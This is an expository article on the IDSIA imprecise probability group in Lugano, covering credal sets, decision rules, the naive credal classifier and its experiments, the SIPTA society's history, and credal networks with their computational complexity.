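# The imprecise probability group at IDSIA: credal classifiers, credal networks and reasoning with sets of probabilities

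## The group, its research community and the idea of a credal set

The Imprecise Probability Group is part of IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, Switzerland. Marco Zaffalon founded it to study how to learn, reason and make decisions when the evidence does not determine a single probability distribution. The group is best known for its work on the naive credal classifier, which can return several classes instead of just one, and on credal networks. A credal network is a Bayesian network (a graph that links variables through conditional probabilities) that uses sets of probabilities instead of single numbers.

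Researchers use credal sets because a single probability can hide how little evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has never been tossed and another has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior over each coin's bias gives heads on the next toss a probability of exactly 1/2 in both cases. The Bayesian's distributions over the bias do record the difference, since the first coin's is flat and the second's is sharply peaked. But the flat distribution was chosen without evidence, and the probability used to bet on the next toss is the same for both coins.

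Imprecise probability is the general name for models that do not represent the probability of an event with a single number. *The Society*, a self-description by the field's learned society, SIPTA, says these models are needed for inference where information is "scarce, vague or conflicting". The term covers interval probabilities, belief functions and several other formalisms, but the Lugano group has worked mostly with sets of probability distributions.

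### Credal sets, lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone considers compatible with the evidence. It is usually closed and convex, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability also equals one minus the lower probability that the event does not happen. If the set has only one member, the lower and upper probabilities are equal, and the theory reduces to ordinary probability theory.

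Qualitative judgements lead naturally to credal sets. *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Antonucci, de Campos and Corani, 2010) illustrates this with that year's football World Cup final between the Netherlands and Spain. If an expert thinks a Dutch win is twice as probable as a draw, and a draw three times as probable as a loss, the probabilities of win, draw and loss must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An expert who says only that a win is more probable than a draw, and a draw more probable than a loss, leaves a triangle of possible distributions with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The probability of a win then lies between 1/3 and 1, a draw between 0 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. Choosing a single distribution from the triangle would add information that the expert did not give.

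The same lecture has an engineering example in which imprecision changes the conclusion. A car's brake fails if its pads fail, or if its sensor, controller and actuator all fail. The failures are independent. The pads have failed with probability 0.2, one of the three devices has certainly failed, and each of the other two has failed with probability 0.8. All three devices have therefore failed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the brake fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.712. Replacing 0.8 with the interval [0.8, 1] and 0.2 with [0, 0.2] changes the answer to [0.64, 1], so failure is still more likely than not under every distribution in the set. Widening [0.8, 1] to [0.7, 1] changes the answer to [0.49, 1]. The slide labels this result "Indecision!" because some distributions in the set now make failure less likely than not.

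### Learning from counts

When the evidence consists of data, the set has to come from a learning rule. The group's early classifiers rest on the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996. For a coin it works as follows. An ordinary Bayesian chooses a prior with two settings: a mean t, the initial guess at the chance of heads, and a weight s, which fixes how much data it takes to move that guess. After n heads in N tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

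(n + st) / (N + s).

Walley's model keeps s fixed and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Each t gives one Bayesian answer, and together the answers fill the interval

[n/(N + s), (n + s)/(N + s)].

Another way to read the formula is to imagine s extra tosses that nobody saw, all tails for the lower bound and all heads for the upper bound.

With s = 1 and no data, the interval is [0, 1], which amounts to no opinion. Three heads in four tosses give [3/5, 4/5], or [0.60, 0.80]. Three hundred heads in 400 tosses give [300/401, 301/401], about [0.748, 0.751]. The observed frequency is 75% in both samples, but the interval's width, s/(N + s), shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.0025, a difference that a single number would not show.

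The model works for any number of categories, and the interval for one category does not depend on how many others there are. A uniform prior lacks this property. Before anyone has drawn a marble from a bag, it gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possible colours are "red" and "other", but 1/3 if they are "red", "blue" and "other". Walley's interval for red is [0, 1] in both cases.

The weak spot is s, which the modeller has to choose without help from the data. Three heads in four tosses give [0.60, 0.80] with s = 1 but [0.50, 0.83] with s = 2, which could matter to a decision with a threshold at 0.55. Letting s range over all positive values does not solve the problem. A prior with a very large s barely moves whatever the data, so the set would always contain some priors that stay near 0 and others that stay near 1, and the interval would remain [0, 1] however much data arrived. Learning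 therefore requires an upper limit on s, and the usual limits of 1 or 2 are conventions.

### Deciding with a set

With one distribution, the standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected payoff. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected payoffs, and the ranges can overlap. The basic relation between options is dominance, where one option has a higher expected payoff than another under every distribution in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compared three decision rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three reject dominated options and reduce to maximising expected utility when the set has one member, but they can disagree when it has more, even in a small example.

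Suppose the chance of heads lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Bet A pays 1 on heads, bet B pays 1 on tails, and option C pays 0.45 for certain.

| Option | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.3 | If 0.5 | If 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Maximality, Walley's rule, discards an option only if another option dominates it. From best to worst, the options rank A, C, B at 0.7 and in the reverse order at 0.3. No option dominates another, so all three survive.

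E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi advocated, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Whatever the chance of heads, the better of A and B has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so C is never best and the rule keeps only A and B.

Maximin (Γ-maximin in the technical literature) takes the option with the best worst case, which is C, the option that E-admissibility ruled out. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains the rule as a game against nature, in which an opponent picks the distribution that is worst for the decision-maker.

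A fourth rule, interval dominance, discards an option only when its highest expected payoff is below the lowest expected payoff of some other option. It is the most permissive of the four and discards nothing here. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) gives all of these definitions.

How far the rules diverge depends on how much C pays. Below 0.3, both bets dominate C and all four rules reject it. Above 0.7, C dominates both bets and every rule selects only C. The choice also depends on which other options are available. Someone who can hold half of A and half of B receives 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. That combination dominates C, so maximality would then reject C as well. Adding such mixtures does not always fix the problems with comparing options in pairs, though, and Schervish and his co-authors found limitations even when every mixture is available.

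Researchers have not agreed on the right rule. In 2013 the Lugano group hosted a workshop on interval probability with about 25 participants. Antonucci (2014) wrote in *Alessandro Antonucci reports on WPMSIIP 2013* that the question of how to evaluate imprecise classifiers seemed to have a satisfactory answer, while decision making was "definitely more open".

### Should probabilities be sharp?

Some philosophers think the approach is mistaken as an account of rational belief. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents always have perfectly sharp probabilities, no matter how unspecific their evidence is. The argument uses two bets on a hypothesis H. The agent is offered one right after the other and knows about both in advance. The first bet loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses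 $10 if H is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it is foolish to refuse both.

An agent with a sharp probability p never refuses both bets. The first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is negative only when p exceeds 0.6, and the second has 25p − 10, which is negative only when p is below 0.4. No p satisfies both conditions. If the agent instead has the interval [0.3, 0.7], each bet by itself has an expected value anywhere from −$2.50 to $7.50. Maximality then permits the agent to refuse both bets, and maximin, applied to each bet in turn, requires it. Elga's challenge is to find a rule for imprecise agents that forbids the double refusal and is otherwise plausible.

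Walley had answered the general demand for sharpness long before, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In his theory, a lower probability is the highest price a person will pay for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and an upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell it. Rationality requires that no opponent can combine the person's trades into a certain loss, and that the prices be consistent with one another. Someone who buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.7 meets both requirements. Walley regards the further demand that the two prices be equal as a dogma of precision, unsupported by argument.

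That answers the older betting arguments, in which the agent faces a sure loss, but not quite Elga's, in which the agent loses nothing and only passes up a sure gain. A reply to Elga has to address sequences of decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, take this to be the key question and argue that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has established his case, and points out that sharp Bayesian theory has trouble with agnosticism.

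One possible solution is for the agent to choose among whole plans. Taking both bets yields $5 under every distribution and refusing both yields nothing, so the first plan dominates the second and all the rules above forbid refusing both. The drawback is that an agent who refused the first bet must now accept the second, although the agent could have refused the same bet had the first never existed. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rational person may let a past refusal count in this way. The answer matters less for a classifier trained on a few dozen records, because Elga's conclusion is about ideal agents, and a doctor reading the output may still want to know that the diagnosis was determined by the prior and not the data.

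### The people in Lugano

Zaffalon came to IDSIA in the late 1990s. By September 2010, when Antonucci and colleagues presented the group at a summer school in Durham, the group had one professor, four researchers and one doctoral student: Zaffalon, Alessandro Antonucci, Cassio de Campos, Giorgio Corani, Alessio Benavoli and Denis Mauá. They worked on the theory of imprecise probability, graphical models, classification, missing data, and data fusion and filtering, with applications ranging from environmental modelling to military decision making.

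The programme of the 2013 workshop broadly shows who worked on what. Corani led the session on classification, where Antonucci saw attention moving from traditional credal classifiers to harder problems such as preference learning. Benavoli co-chaired the day on learning, de Campos led the discussion of inference in graphical models, and Mauá led the one on decision making and evaluation. Antonucci specialises in robust graphical models.

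Three of the six have since left. De Campos is at Eindhoven University of Technology, where he co-supervises Justyna Dąbrowska, a doctoral student who wrote the society's report on its 2025 symposium. Benavoli moved to Ireland to take a post at Trinity College Dublin, and Mauá went to the University of São Paulo. Antonucci and Corani stayed in Lugano. The collaborations and the interest in the subject have continued. The proceedings in PMLR's *International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities* (2025) include a paper by Benavoli, Zaffalon and their IDSIA colleague Alessandro Facchini, and two on credal networks, one co-written by de Campos and the other by Mauá. ELLIS UnConference's *Accepted Posters* (2026) lists de Campos's work on imprecise probabilities and privacy in Bayesian networks for a meeting in Paris on 8 December 2026.

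The group grew well beyond its original subject. According to *Marco Zaffalon*, an undated biography from USI, one of IDSIA's two parent universities, he leads 30 full-time researchers in probabilistic machine learning. *Trusting (Gen)AI* (Zaffalon, 2025), the announcement of a seminar in Turin, puts the group's peak at 40 and his competitive grants at 17 million Swiss francs. Azzimonti, a statistician who works mainly on Gaussian processes and forecasting, still introduces himself as a member of the Imprecise Probability Group, which suggests that the name now covers a good deal of ordinary Bayesian work. In 2020 Zaffalon also co-founded Artificialy, an AI engineering company in Lugano, where he is chief scientist. It had 35 employees in October 2025.

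### The society and its symposia

The group's research community is small, and Lugano has been one of its centres from early on. Walley and Gert de Cooman, a mathematician at Ghent, conceived the Imprecise Probabilities Project in 1996. The first International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities, ISIPTA, met in Ghent in 1999. According to SIPTA, researchers in economics, statistics, artificial intelligence, psychology and other fields had until then developed such ideas piecemeal. The symposium's success encouraged the founding of SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications, in February 2002.

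The symposium has met every odd year since 1999, and SIPTA lists Lugano as the host of two of its fourteen editions. Zaffalon chaired the 2003 meeting there and Antonucci helped with the local organisation, according to SIPTA's committee page. The symposium returned to Lugano in July 2017 as a joint event with ECSQARU, a European conference on reasoning with uncertainty (SIPTA, 2017). Lugano also hosted the first SIPTA school, in July 2004. These week-long courses take place in even years, and SIPTA counted 55 people at Bristol in 2022 and 47 participants at Ghent in 2024.

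Members of the group have held office in the society for most of its existence. According to SIPTA's committee lists, Zaffalon was its first secretary, from 2002 to 2006, and then president until July 2009. Antonucci was executive editor from 2006 to 2011 and treasurer from 2011 to 2013 and again from 2019 to 2021. Benavoli was treasurer from 2015 to 2019. De Campos, who had by then left Lugano, was executive editor from July 2021 to February 2022. In the most recent election, announced in July 2025, members again chose Antonucci as treasurer, with Enrique Miranda as president (SIPTA, 2025).

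At its general meeting in Lugano in 2017, SIPTA recorded a steady fall in submissions to its symposium, from 72 in 1999 to 35 in 2017 (SIPTA, 2017). Zaffalon called the situation critical and asked for a committee to draw up proposals. Benavoli added that a symposium with few papers is also in financial difficulty. Linda van der Gaag, a computer scientist, blamed part of the fall on the growing pressure to attend large conferences, which also affected other meetings of that size. The outgoing president, Matthias Troffaes, saw plenty of grant money and a healthy presence at other conferences, but said the symposium was still very much about theory.

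The evidence from the 2025 symposium, held in Bielefeld from 15 to 18 July, is mixed. The proceedings contain 27 papers, whereas 40 were presented in Innsbruck in 2011, according to SIPTA's *Event Reports*. The comparison is rough, because SIPTA's *Call for papers* allowed authors to keep accepted papers out of the 2025 proceedings, and neither figure measures submissions. Dąbrowska (2025), in *Report on ISIPTA 2025*, describes sessions ranging from quantum cryptography to financial risk and reports that membership rose by 10% after the event, to roughly 150. Competition for office also increased. The society held no vote in 2023 because there were exactly as many candidates as posts (SIPTA, 2023), but it held one in 2025.

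Between symposia, the society has held online seminars since June 2022, which Destercke (2026) still announces as monthly events. LMU Munich's *2026 Summer School on Imprecise Probabilities in Munich* (2026) reports a week in July that covered topics from foundations and philosophy to machine learning. None of its ten lecturers had been among the six at Lugano in 2010. Thomas Augustin, a central figure among the Munich statisticians and a founder of the society, had died the previous winter. SIPTA's *News* (2026) carried his obituary in January; he had attended every symposium since Ghent. The next symposium is due in 2027, and SIPTA's list of editions does not yet name a host.

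## The naive credal classifier: when one class is not enough

A classifier assigns a new case to a class, such as a diagnosis, on the basis of its attributes, such as symptoms and test results. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest, learns from past cases with known classes. It assumes that the attributes are independent of one another within each class, so the probability of class c together with attribute values a₁ to aₖ is

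P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × … × P(aₖ | c).

The classifier picks the class with the largest product. Each factor comes from counting how often a value occurs in a class, so naive Bayes can work with little data. The independence assumption is often false, but *Federated Learning with Discriminative Naive Bayes Classifier* (2025) notes that the method is still frequently competitive in accuracy and remains widely used.

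The probabilities naive Bayes assigns are less reliable than the classes it chooses. De Campos, Antonucci and Corani (2010), in *Classification with Imprecise Probability*, point out that it often gives the top class a probability close to 1 because it counts related attributes as separate pieces of evidence. Naive Bayes also usually starts from a uniform prior, and when few past cases resemble the new one, a different prior could change the predicted class. A classifier with only one prior cannot detect this. On an agricultural data set, *Credal Classification for Mining Environmental Data* (2002) found that common ways of expressing prior ignorance outweighed the data and produced overconfident predictions.

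### A set of priors in place of one

*A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (Zaffalon, 1999), presented at the first ISIPTA symposium, extended naive Bayes to credal sets. At the next symposium, *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) added a way to learn the sets from data with Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. The journal version, *The naive credal classifier*, appeared in 2002. The naive credal classifier (NCC) applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and returns every class that no other class dominates, so it returns several classes when the most probable class depends on the prior.

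Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, give a test of dominance that needs only counts. With s = 1, the prior has the weight of one imaginary extra case. To find out whether class c' dominates class c'', the test looks for the prior that is least favourable to c'. A share t of the imaginary case goes to c'' and matches the new case in every attribute. The rest, 1 − t, goes to c' and matches the new case in none. Class c' dominates c'' if the minimum over t in (0, 1) of

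[(n(c'') + t) / (n(c') + 1 − t)]^(k−1) × ∏ⱼ n(aⱼ, c') / (n(aⱼ, c'') + t)

exceeds 1. Here n(c') is the number of training cases in class c', n(aⱼ, c') is the number of those that share the new case's value of attribute j, and ∏ multiplies over the k attributes.

Suppose there are 20 training cases and two attributes. Class c' has 12 cases, of which 2 match the new case on the first attribute and 6 match it on the second. Class c'' has 8 cases, of which 1 matches on the first attribute and 4 match on the second. Raw frequencies give c' a score of 12/20 × 2/12 × 6/12 = 0.05 and c'' 8/20 × 1/8 × 4/8 = 0.025, so c' has a probability of 2/3.

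The minimum in the dominance test is only 0.90, approached as t goes to 1. At that point c'' has nine cases, with two and five matches, so one more record would be enough to reverse the prediction. Exchanging the classes gives 0.31, so neither class dominates and NCC returns both. Over the set of priors, the probability of c' ranges from 0.47 to 0.76, which includes one half.

With ten times the data in the same proportions, raw frequencies still give c' a probability of 2/3. But the minimum rises to about 1.80, so NCC returns c' alone. With more than two classes, NCC repeats the test for every pair and drops each class that loses to another.

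### Missing values

Real records have missing values, and most classifiers skip them. This is safe if the values are missing at random, meaning that, given the observed data, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. A sensor breakdown usually produces such gaps, but people may decline to answer a question because of what their answer would be.

De Campos and colleagues illustrate the danger with a poll of three left-wing and three right-wing voters. All the left-wing voters answer, but two of the right-wing voters refuse. Ignoring the refusals puts the right's share at 1/4, when it is really 1/2. Filling in the two missing answers in every possible way gives a range from 1/6 to 1/2, which is vague but contains the true share. Nobody can tell from the four answers alone whether the refusals were random.

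In *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2009) show how the same assumption could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Their example uses Asia, a well-known artificial Bayesian network for lung disease. A breathless patient either smokes or has recently visited Asia, but not both, and the notes do not record which. The network gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.258 and cancer 0.052 if the patient has visited Asia, but 0.042 and 0.423 if the patient smokes, so the doctor needs to ask which is true.

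If the doctor instead assumes that the information is missing at random, the network averages the two possibilities. Smoking is far more common than travel to Asia, so the average is close to the smoker's figures, and the probability of cancer is 0.418. An abnormal X-ray then raises it to 0.859. In the example, the patient had been to Asia. With that information, the same X-ray result makes the probability of tuberculosis 0.754 and that of cancer only 0.151.

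Zaffalon's conservative inference rule lets the user state which gaps are random. It treats those gaps in the usual way. For the unexplained gaps, it computes the answer under every possible completion of the data. For the patient above, this gives cancer a lower probability of 0.052 and an upper probability of 0.423. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that, under broad conditions, the rule's conclusions are consistent with one another and with the initial assessments.

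NCC2, the 2008 version of the classifier, applies this rule to naive classification. The original NCC considered every way of filling in the missing training values, but it assumed that values in the new case were missing at random. NCC2 lets the user declare whether each attribute's values are missing at random or for unknown reasons, separately for the training data and the new case.

Trying all the completions would take exponential time, but for gaps in the training data the dominance test needs only the completion least favourable to c'. NCC2 therefore counts every unexplained gap in class c' as a mismatch with the new case, which gives a lower count, and every unexplained gap in c'' as a match, which gives an upper count. It then uses these counts in the formula above. Gaps in the new case require a further minimisation, which Corani and Zaffalon solve exactly in polynomial time.

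A few missing values can change the answer. In the example with 200 cases, suppose that 10 of the 400 attribute values are missing, all for the first attribute in cases of c'', and that 10 of the other 70 cases of c'' match the new case on that attribute. If the gaps are random, the minimum is 1.57 and NCC2 returns c' alone. If they are unexplained, the upper count is 20, the minimum falls to 0.94 and NCC2 returns both classes.

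### The 2008 experiment

Corani and Zaffalon tested NCC2 on 18 complete data sets from the public UCI repository. They split each one into equal training and test halves, deleted attribute values at random with a probability of 5%, and repeated the deletion 100 times. Naive Bayes was right in 80.5% of cases overall. The table shows how its accuracy varied with the output of NCC2.

| | NCC2 treats all gaps as random | NCC2 treats no gap as random |
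|---|---|---|
| Cases with a single class (determinacy) | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes on the other cases | 48.4% | 74.2% |
| Average number of classes in an indeterminate prediction | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Indeterminate predictions that contain the true class | 84.0% | 97.9% |

The last two rows cover only the data sets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average. When NCC2 gives a single class, it is almost always the one that naive Bayes gives, so NCC2 is useful for flagging the other cases, where it gives more than one class. Naive Bayes was less accurate on those cases in every data set. They made up only 9% of the total when NCC2 treated the gaps as random, so the drop was not visible in the overall accuracy of 80.5%.

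More data make such cases rarer but do not eliminate them. De Campos and colleagues report a test on 4,500 images of textures in 24 classes, with no missing values. Naive Bayes was right 92% of the time. On the 5% of images where its prediction depended on the prior, its accuracy fell to 56%, although it gave half of these predictions a probability above 90%. For the same images, NCC returned 2.4 classes on average and included the right one 85% of the time.

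NCC2 does more than pick out the cases in which naive Bayes is close to undecided, so a threshold on the naive Bayes probability would not do the same job. Corani and Zaffalon tested this on SPECT, a two-class data set of 267 heart scans, using 67 for training and 200 for testing. NCC2 returned both classes whenever the naive Bayes probability of the predicted class was below 75%, and on those cases naive Bayes did no better than guessing. Above 80%, NCC2 returned one class for some cases and both for others. Naive Bayes was much less accurate where NCC2 returned both, even among cases with similar probabilities.

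Conversely, on Spambase, a larger two-class data set, NCC2 gave a single class for about 40% of the cases in which the naive Bayes probability was between 50% and 55%. This happens because the width of the NCC2 interval depends on how much information the training data contain about cases like the new one. A narrow interval can lie just above one half, and a wide one can include one half even if naive Bayes gives a high probability.

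The pattern held across all 18 data sets. NCC2 with random gaps was indeterminate for 1.5% of the cases where the naive Bayes probability was above 90%. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of these, compared with 94% of the rest. This is good evidence that NCC2 adds information to the naive Bayes probability. It is weaker evidence against thresholds in general, because a classifier with more accurate probabilities would be a stronger competitor.

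Detavernier and De Bock (2026) name this finding as an inspiration for their method in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*. They use a version of NCC with an adjustable credal set to measure how far a naive Bayes classifier's probabilities can move before its prediction changes. The method gives a score for each prediction instead of a set of classes. In their tests, predictions with higher scores tended to be right more often, and the scores were competitive with other indicators of trustworthiness.

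### Too much caution

The clearest weakness of NCC2 is its low determinacy, which is 33% in the table. Naive Bayes was still right in 74.2% of the cases where NCC2 returned several classes, so much of the caution was unnecessary. Determinacy also drops quickly as the number of missing values grows. On Waveform, a data set with 40 attributes, it fell to 1.2% when about 7.5% of the values were missing.

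Corani and Zaffalon reply that NCC2 has to allow for much worse patterns of missing values than the simple ones in these tests. They constructed such a pattern with the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, using three votes to predict each member's party. They deleted two of the three votes for about a quarter of the training cases, all from one party, and for about a quarter of the test cases, all from the other party.

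Naive Bayes scored 88.2% in cross-validation on the training data but only 71.4% on the test data. NCC2, treating none of the missing values as missing at random, gave a single class for 55.3% of the test cases and was right on 99.2% of those. The example is deliberately extreme, because the pattern reverses between training and testing, but it shows that a standard evaluation can overlook the damage done by missing values.

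They advise using fewer attributes and assuming that values are missing at random wherever that is plausible. On Waveform, selecting 14 attributes raised determinacy from 1.2% to 10.2%, and assuming randomness for the missing values in half of those attributes raised it to 58.5%.

Another option is to record which values a missing entry could have had. In a data set on eucalyptus trees, 35 test cases lacked a value for vigour, which had seven categories. NCC2 returned all five classes for each case. After the researchers excluded two of the seven categories, it returned only the correct class for 32 of the 35. They chose the exclusions themselves, so the result shows how much such knowledge could help if an expert could supply it.

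### Zero counts and two repairs

The eucalyptus cases were so difficult because of a weakness that NCC2 inherited from NCC. If no training case in class c' has the new case's value for some attribute, one factor in the dominance test is zero. This makes the minimum zero, so c' cannot dominate any other class, however strongly the other attributes favour it.

Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011), in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, give an example with 100 training cases, 50 in each of two classes. The new case's value of the first attribute occurs in all 50 cases of the first class and in one case of the second. Its value of the second attribute occurs in no cases of the first class and in one case of the second. Naive Bayes with a uniform prior chooses the first class, but NCC returns both.

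A class that never occurs in the training data can also survive the test. Suppose c' has 50 cases and c'' has none, and each of the new case's five attribute values occurs in 40% of the c' cases. The minimum is 50 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.51, which is below 1, so c' does not dominate c''.

Corani and Benavoli proposed a repair in 2010 that mixes every prior in the set with the uniform prior of naive Bayes. The mixing weight ε runs from 0, which gives NCC, to 1, which gives naive Bayes. De Campos and colleagues tried a weight of 0.05 on data about stored squash, and determinacy rose from 32% to 42%. The accuracy of naive Bayes rose from 70% to 80% on the determinate cases and fell from 64% to 56% on the indeterminate ones, so the classifier with the restricted set of priors was better at separating easy cases from hard ones. Unlike in Walley's model, however, its intervals depend on how many categories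 the modeller lists. The user also has to choose ε, and on two other data sets, raising it produced more single answers but a higher share of them were wrong.

Antonucci and colleagues replaced the set of priors. Their variant starts from all possible naive Bayes models and keeps those under which the data are at least α times as probable as under the best-fitting model. It also counts the new case as data, with its class unknown, which penalises models that make the new case nearly impossible. In the example with 100 cases, the variant returns the first class alone for any α of at least 0.22.

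On nine two-class data sets, the variant and the restricted classifier performed almost identically when their determinacy was similar. On data about German credit applicants, for instance, the variant had a determinacy of 95.7% and an accuracy of 75.7% on single-class answers, compared with 96.1% and 75.6% for the restricted classifier. The ability to find hard cases therefore does not seem to depend on Walley's model, though α, like ε, still has to be chosen.

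Both repairs keep the independence assumption. One attempt to relax it lets each attribute depend on one other attribute as well as the class. This usually improves on naive Bayes in ordinary Bayesian classification, but de Campos and colleagues found that the credal version was generally less determinate than NCC because its more detailed tables of counts contain many more zeros. Some newer methods avoid the assumption, and *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) lists this among the advantages of its deep-learning classifiers over credal classifiers based on Bayesian networks.

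### When near-ignorance prevents learning

Before any data arrive, Walley's model gives every class a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, a state known as near-ignorance. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that no amount of data can change these values if every observation has some chance of being wrong.

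Their main example is a medical test with known error rates, which researchers use to estimate how common a disease is. The set of priors includes some that make it almost certain that nobody is ill. One positive result from a perfect test would refute this, but any positive result from an imperfect test could be a false alarm. A thousand positive results in a row would be extremely improbable if nobody were ill, but still possible, and the set always contains a prior extreme enough to outweigh them. The same argument applies to priors that make it almost certain that everybody is ill. The lower and upper probabilities that the next person is ill therefore stay at 0 and 1, however many people are tested.

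Any error rate above zero, however small, prevents learning with a near-ignorant set of priors. Statisticians can safely ignore an error rate of one in a million when they use a single ordinary prior, because it would hardly affect the estimate. NCC avoids the problem only because it treats every recorded class and attribute value as correct. If it allowed for a small chance of error in every class label, it could learn nothing about how common the classes are.

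Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is a doubtful starting point for real applications, and suggest looking for priors that are still very weak but exclude the most extreme distributions. The restricted classifier uses such priors whenever ε is above zero. Corani and Benavoli accepted this small loss of generality to deal with zero counts, but it also means that the theorem does not apply to their classifier.

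## Credal networks: definition, computation and causal bounds

Naive Bayes is a small Bayesian network, with one arrow from the class to each attribute. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables. Each variable has a table with one probability distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Given its parents, a variable is independent of all other variables except its descendants. The probability of a full set of values is therefore a product of one entry from each table, so small tables can describe a distribution over many variables.

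A credal network keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but replaces each distribution in the tables with a credal set. *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) dates the first work to around 1990. Fabio Cozman set out the theory in 2000, and groups in Lugano, Granada, Ghent and São Paulo have developed it.

Picking one distribution from each local set produces an ordinary Bayesian network. The strong extension is the convex hull of all the networks these choices can produce. Updating a credal network means finding the lower and upper probability of a variable over this set after observing other variables. These extremes always occur at networks built from the corners of the local sets, so the search is finite.

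### A network with two variables

Let a mean that a patient has a disease and b that a test is positive. Suppose P(a) lies in [0.2, 0.4], P(b | a) in [0.7, 0.9] and P(b | not a) in [0.1, 0.3]. The probability of a positive test is

P(b) = P(a) P(b | a) + (1 − P(a)) P(b | not a).

It is smallest when all three numbers are at their lower ends, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The upper ends give 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

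After a positive test, the probability of disease is P(a and b) / P(b). It is lowest when P(a) and P(b | a) take their lowest values and P(b | not a) takes its highest, which gives 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. The opposite values give the maximum, 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86.

Bounding the numerator and denominator separately would give the wrong answer. P(a and b) lies in [0.14, 0.36] and P(b) in [0.22, 0.54], but dividing 0.36 by 0.22 gives 1.64, which is not a probability. The numerator reaches 0.36 only when P(a) is 0.4, while the denominator falls to 0.22 only when P(a) is 0.2, so the optimisation has to use the same Bayesian network for both.

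This example has three intervals and therefore 2³ = 8 corner networks, few enough to check by hand. If 20 binary variables in a network each have two binary parents, the network has at least 80 intervals and therefore at least 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, corner networks.

### Two meanings of independence

The strong extension relies on strong independence, which requires two variables to be independent in the ordinary sense under every corner distribution of their joint credal set. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning the value of the first leaves the credal set for the second unchanged. Epistemic irrelevance is weaker than strong independence and can hold in one direction but not the other.

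Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance can give different answers even for two coins. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which each coin has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability that the coins agree is 1/2 under strong independence, but 5/11 (about 0.45) if each coin is only epistemically irrelevant to the other.

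The lower value comes from a distribution that gives two heads a probability of 2/11 and each of the other three outcomes 3/11. Under this distribution, the second coin's chance of heads is 0.4 if the first lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. The coins are slightly correlated, but both probabilities stay within the original interval, so epistemic irrelevance allows the distribution, although strong independence excludes it.

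The choice between strong independence and epistemic irrelevance depends on what the credal sets represent. Strong independence suits cases where one correct Bayesian network exists and only its probabilities are uncertain. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, prefer epistemic irrelevance when an expert's beliefs are themselves imprecise and no exact network underlies them. Epistemic irrelevance is the weaker assumption and generally gives wider bounds.

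The choice of independence concept also changes the computation. Under strong independence, researchers can adapt algorithms for Bayesian networks, because every corner of the joint set is still a product of local probabilities. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017) explains that this product formula fails under epistemic irrelevance, so researchers have to develop new algorithms. A general method uses linear programming, but the programs grow exponentially with the size of the network.

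### How hard updating is

Computation time depends on the shape of the graph, the number of values per variable and the notion of independence. In a tree, each node has at most one parent. In a polytree, a node can have several parents, but at most one path connects any two nodes when the direction of the arrows is ignored. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

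| Graph | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | NP-hard, even with three values per variable | Polynomial |
| Polytree, binary variables | Polynomial (2U) | No polynomial algorithm known in 2013 |
| Polytree, three or more values | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General graph | Harder still (NP^PP-hard) | Harder still (NP^PP-hard) |

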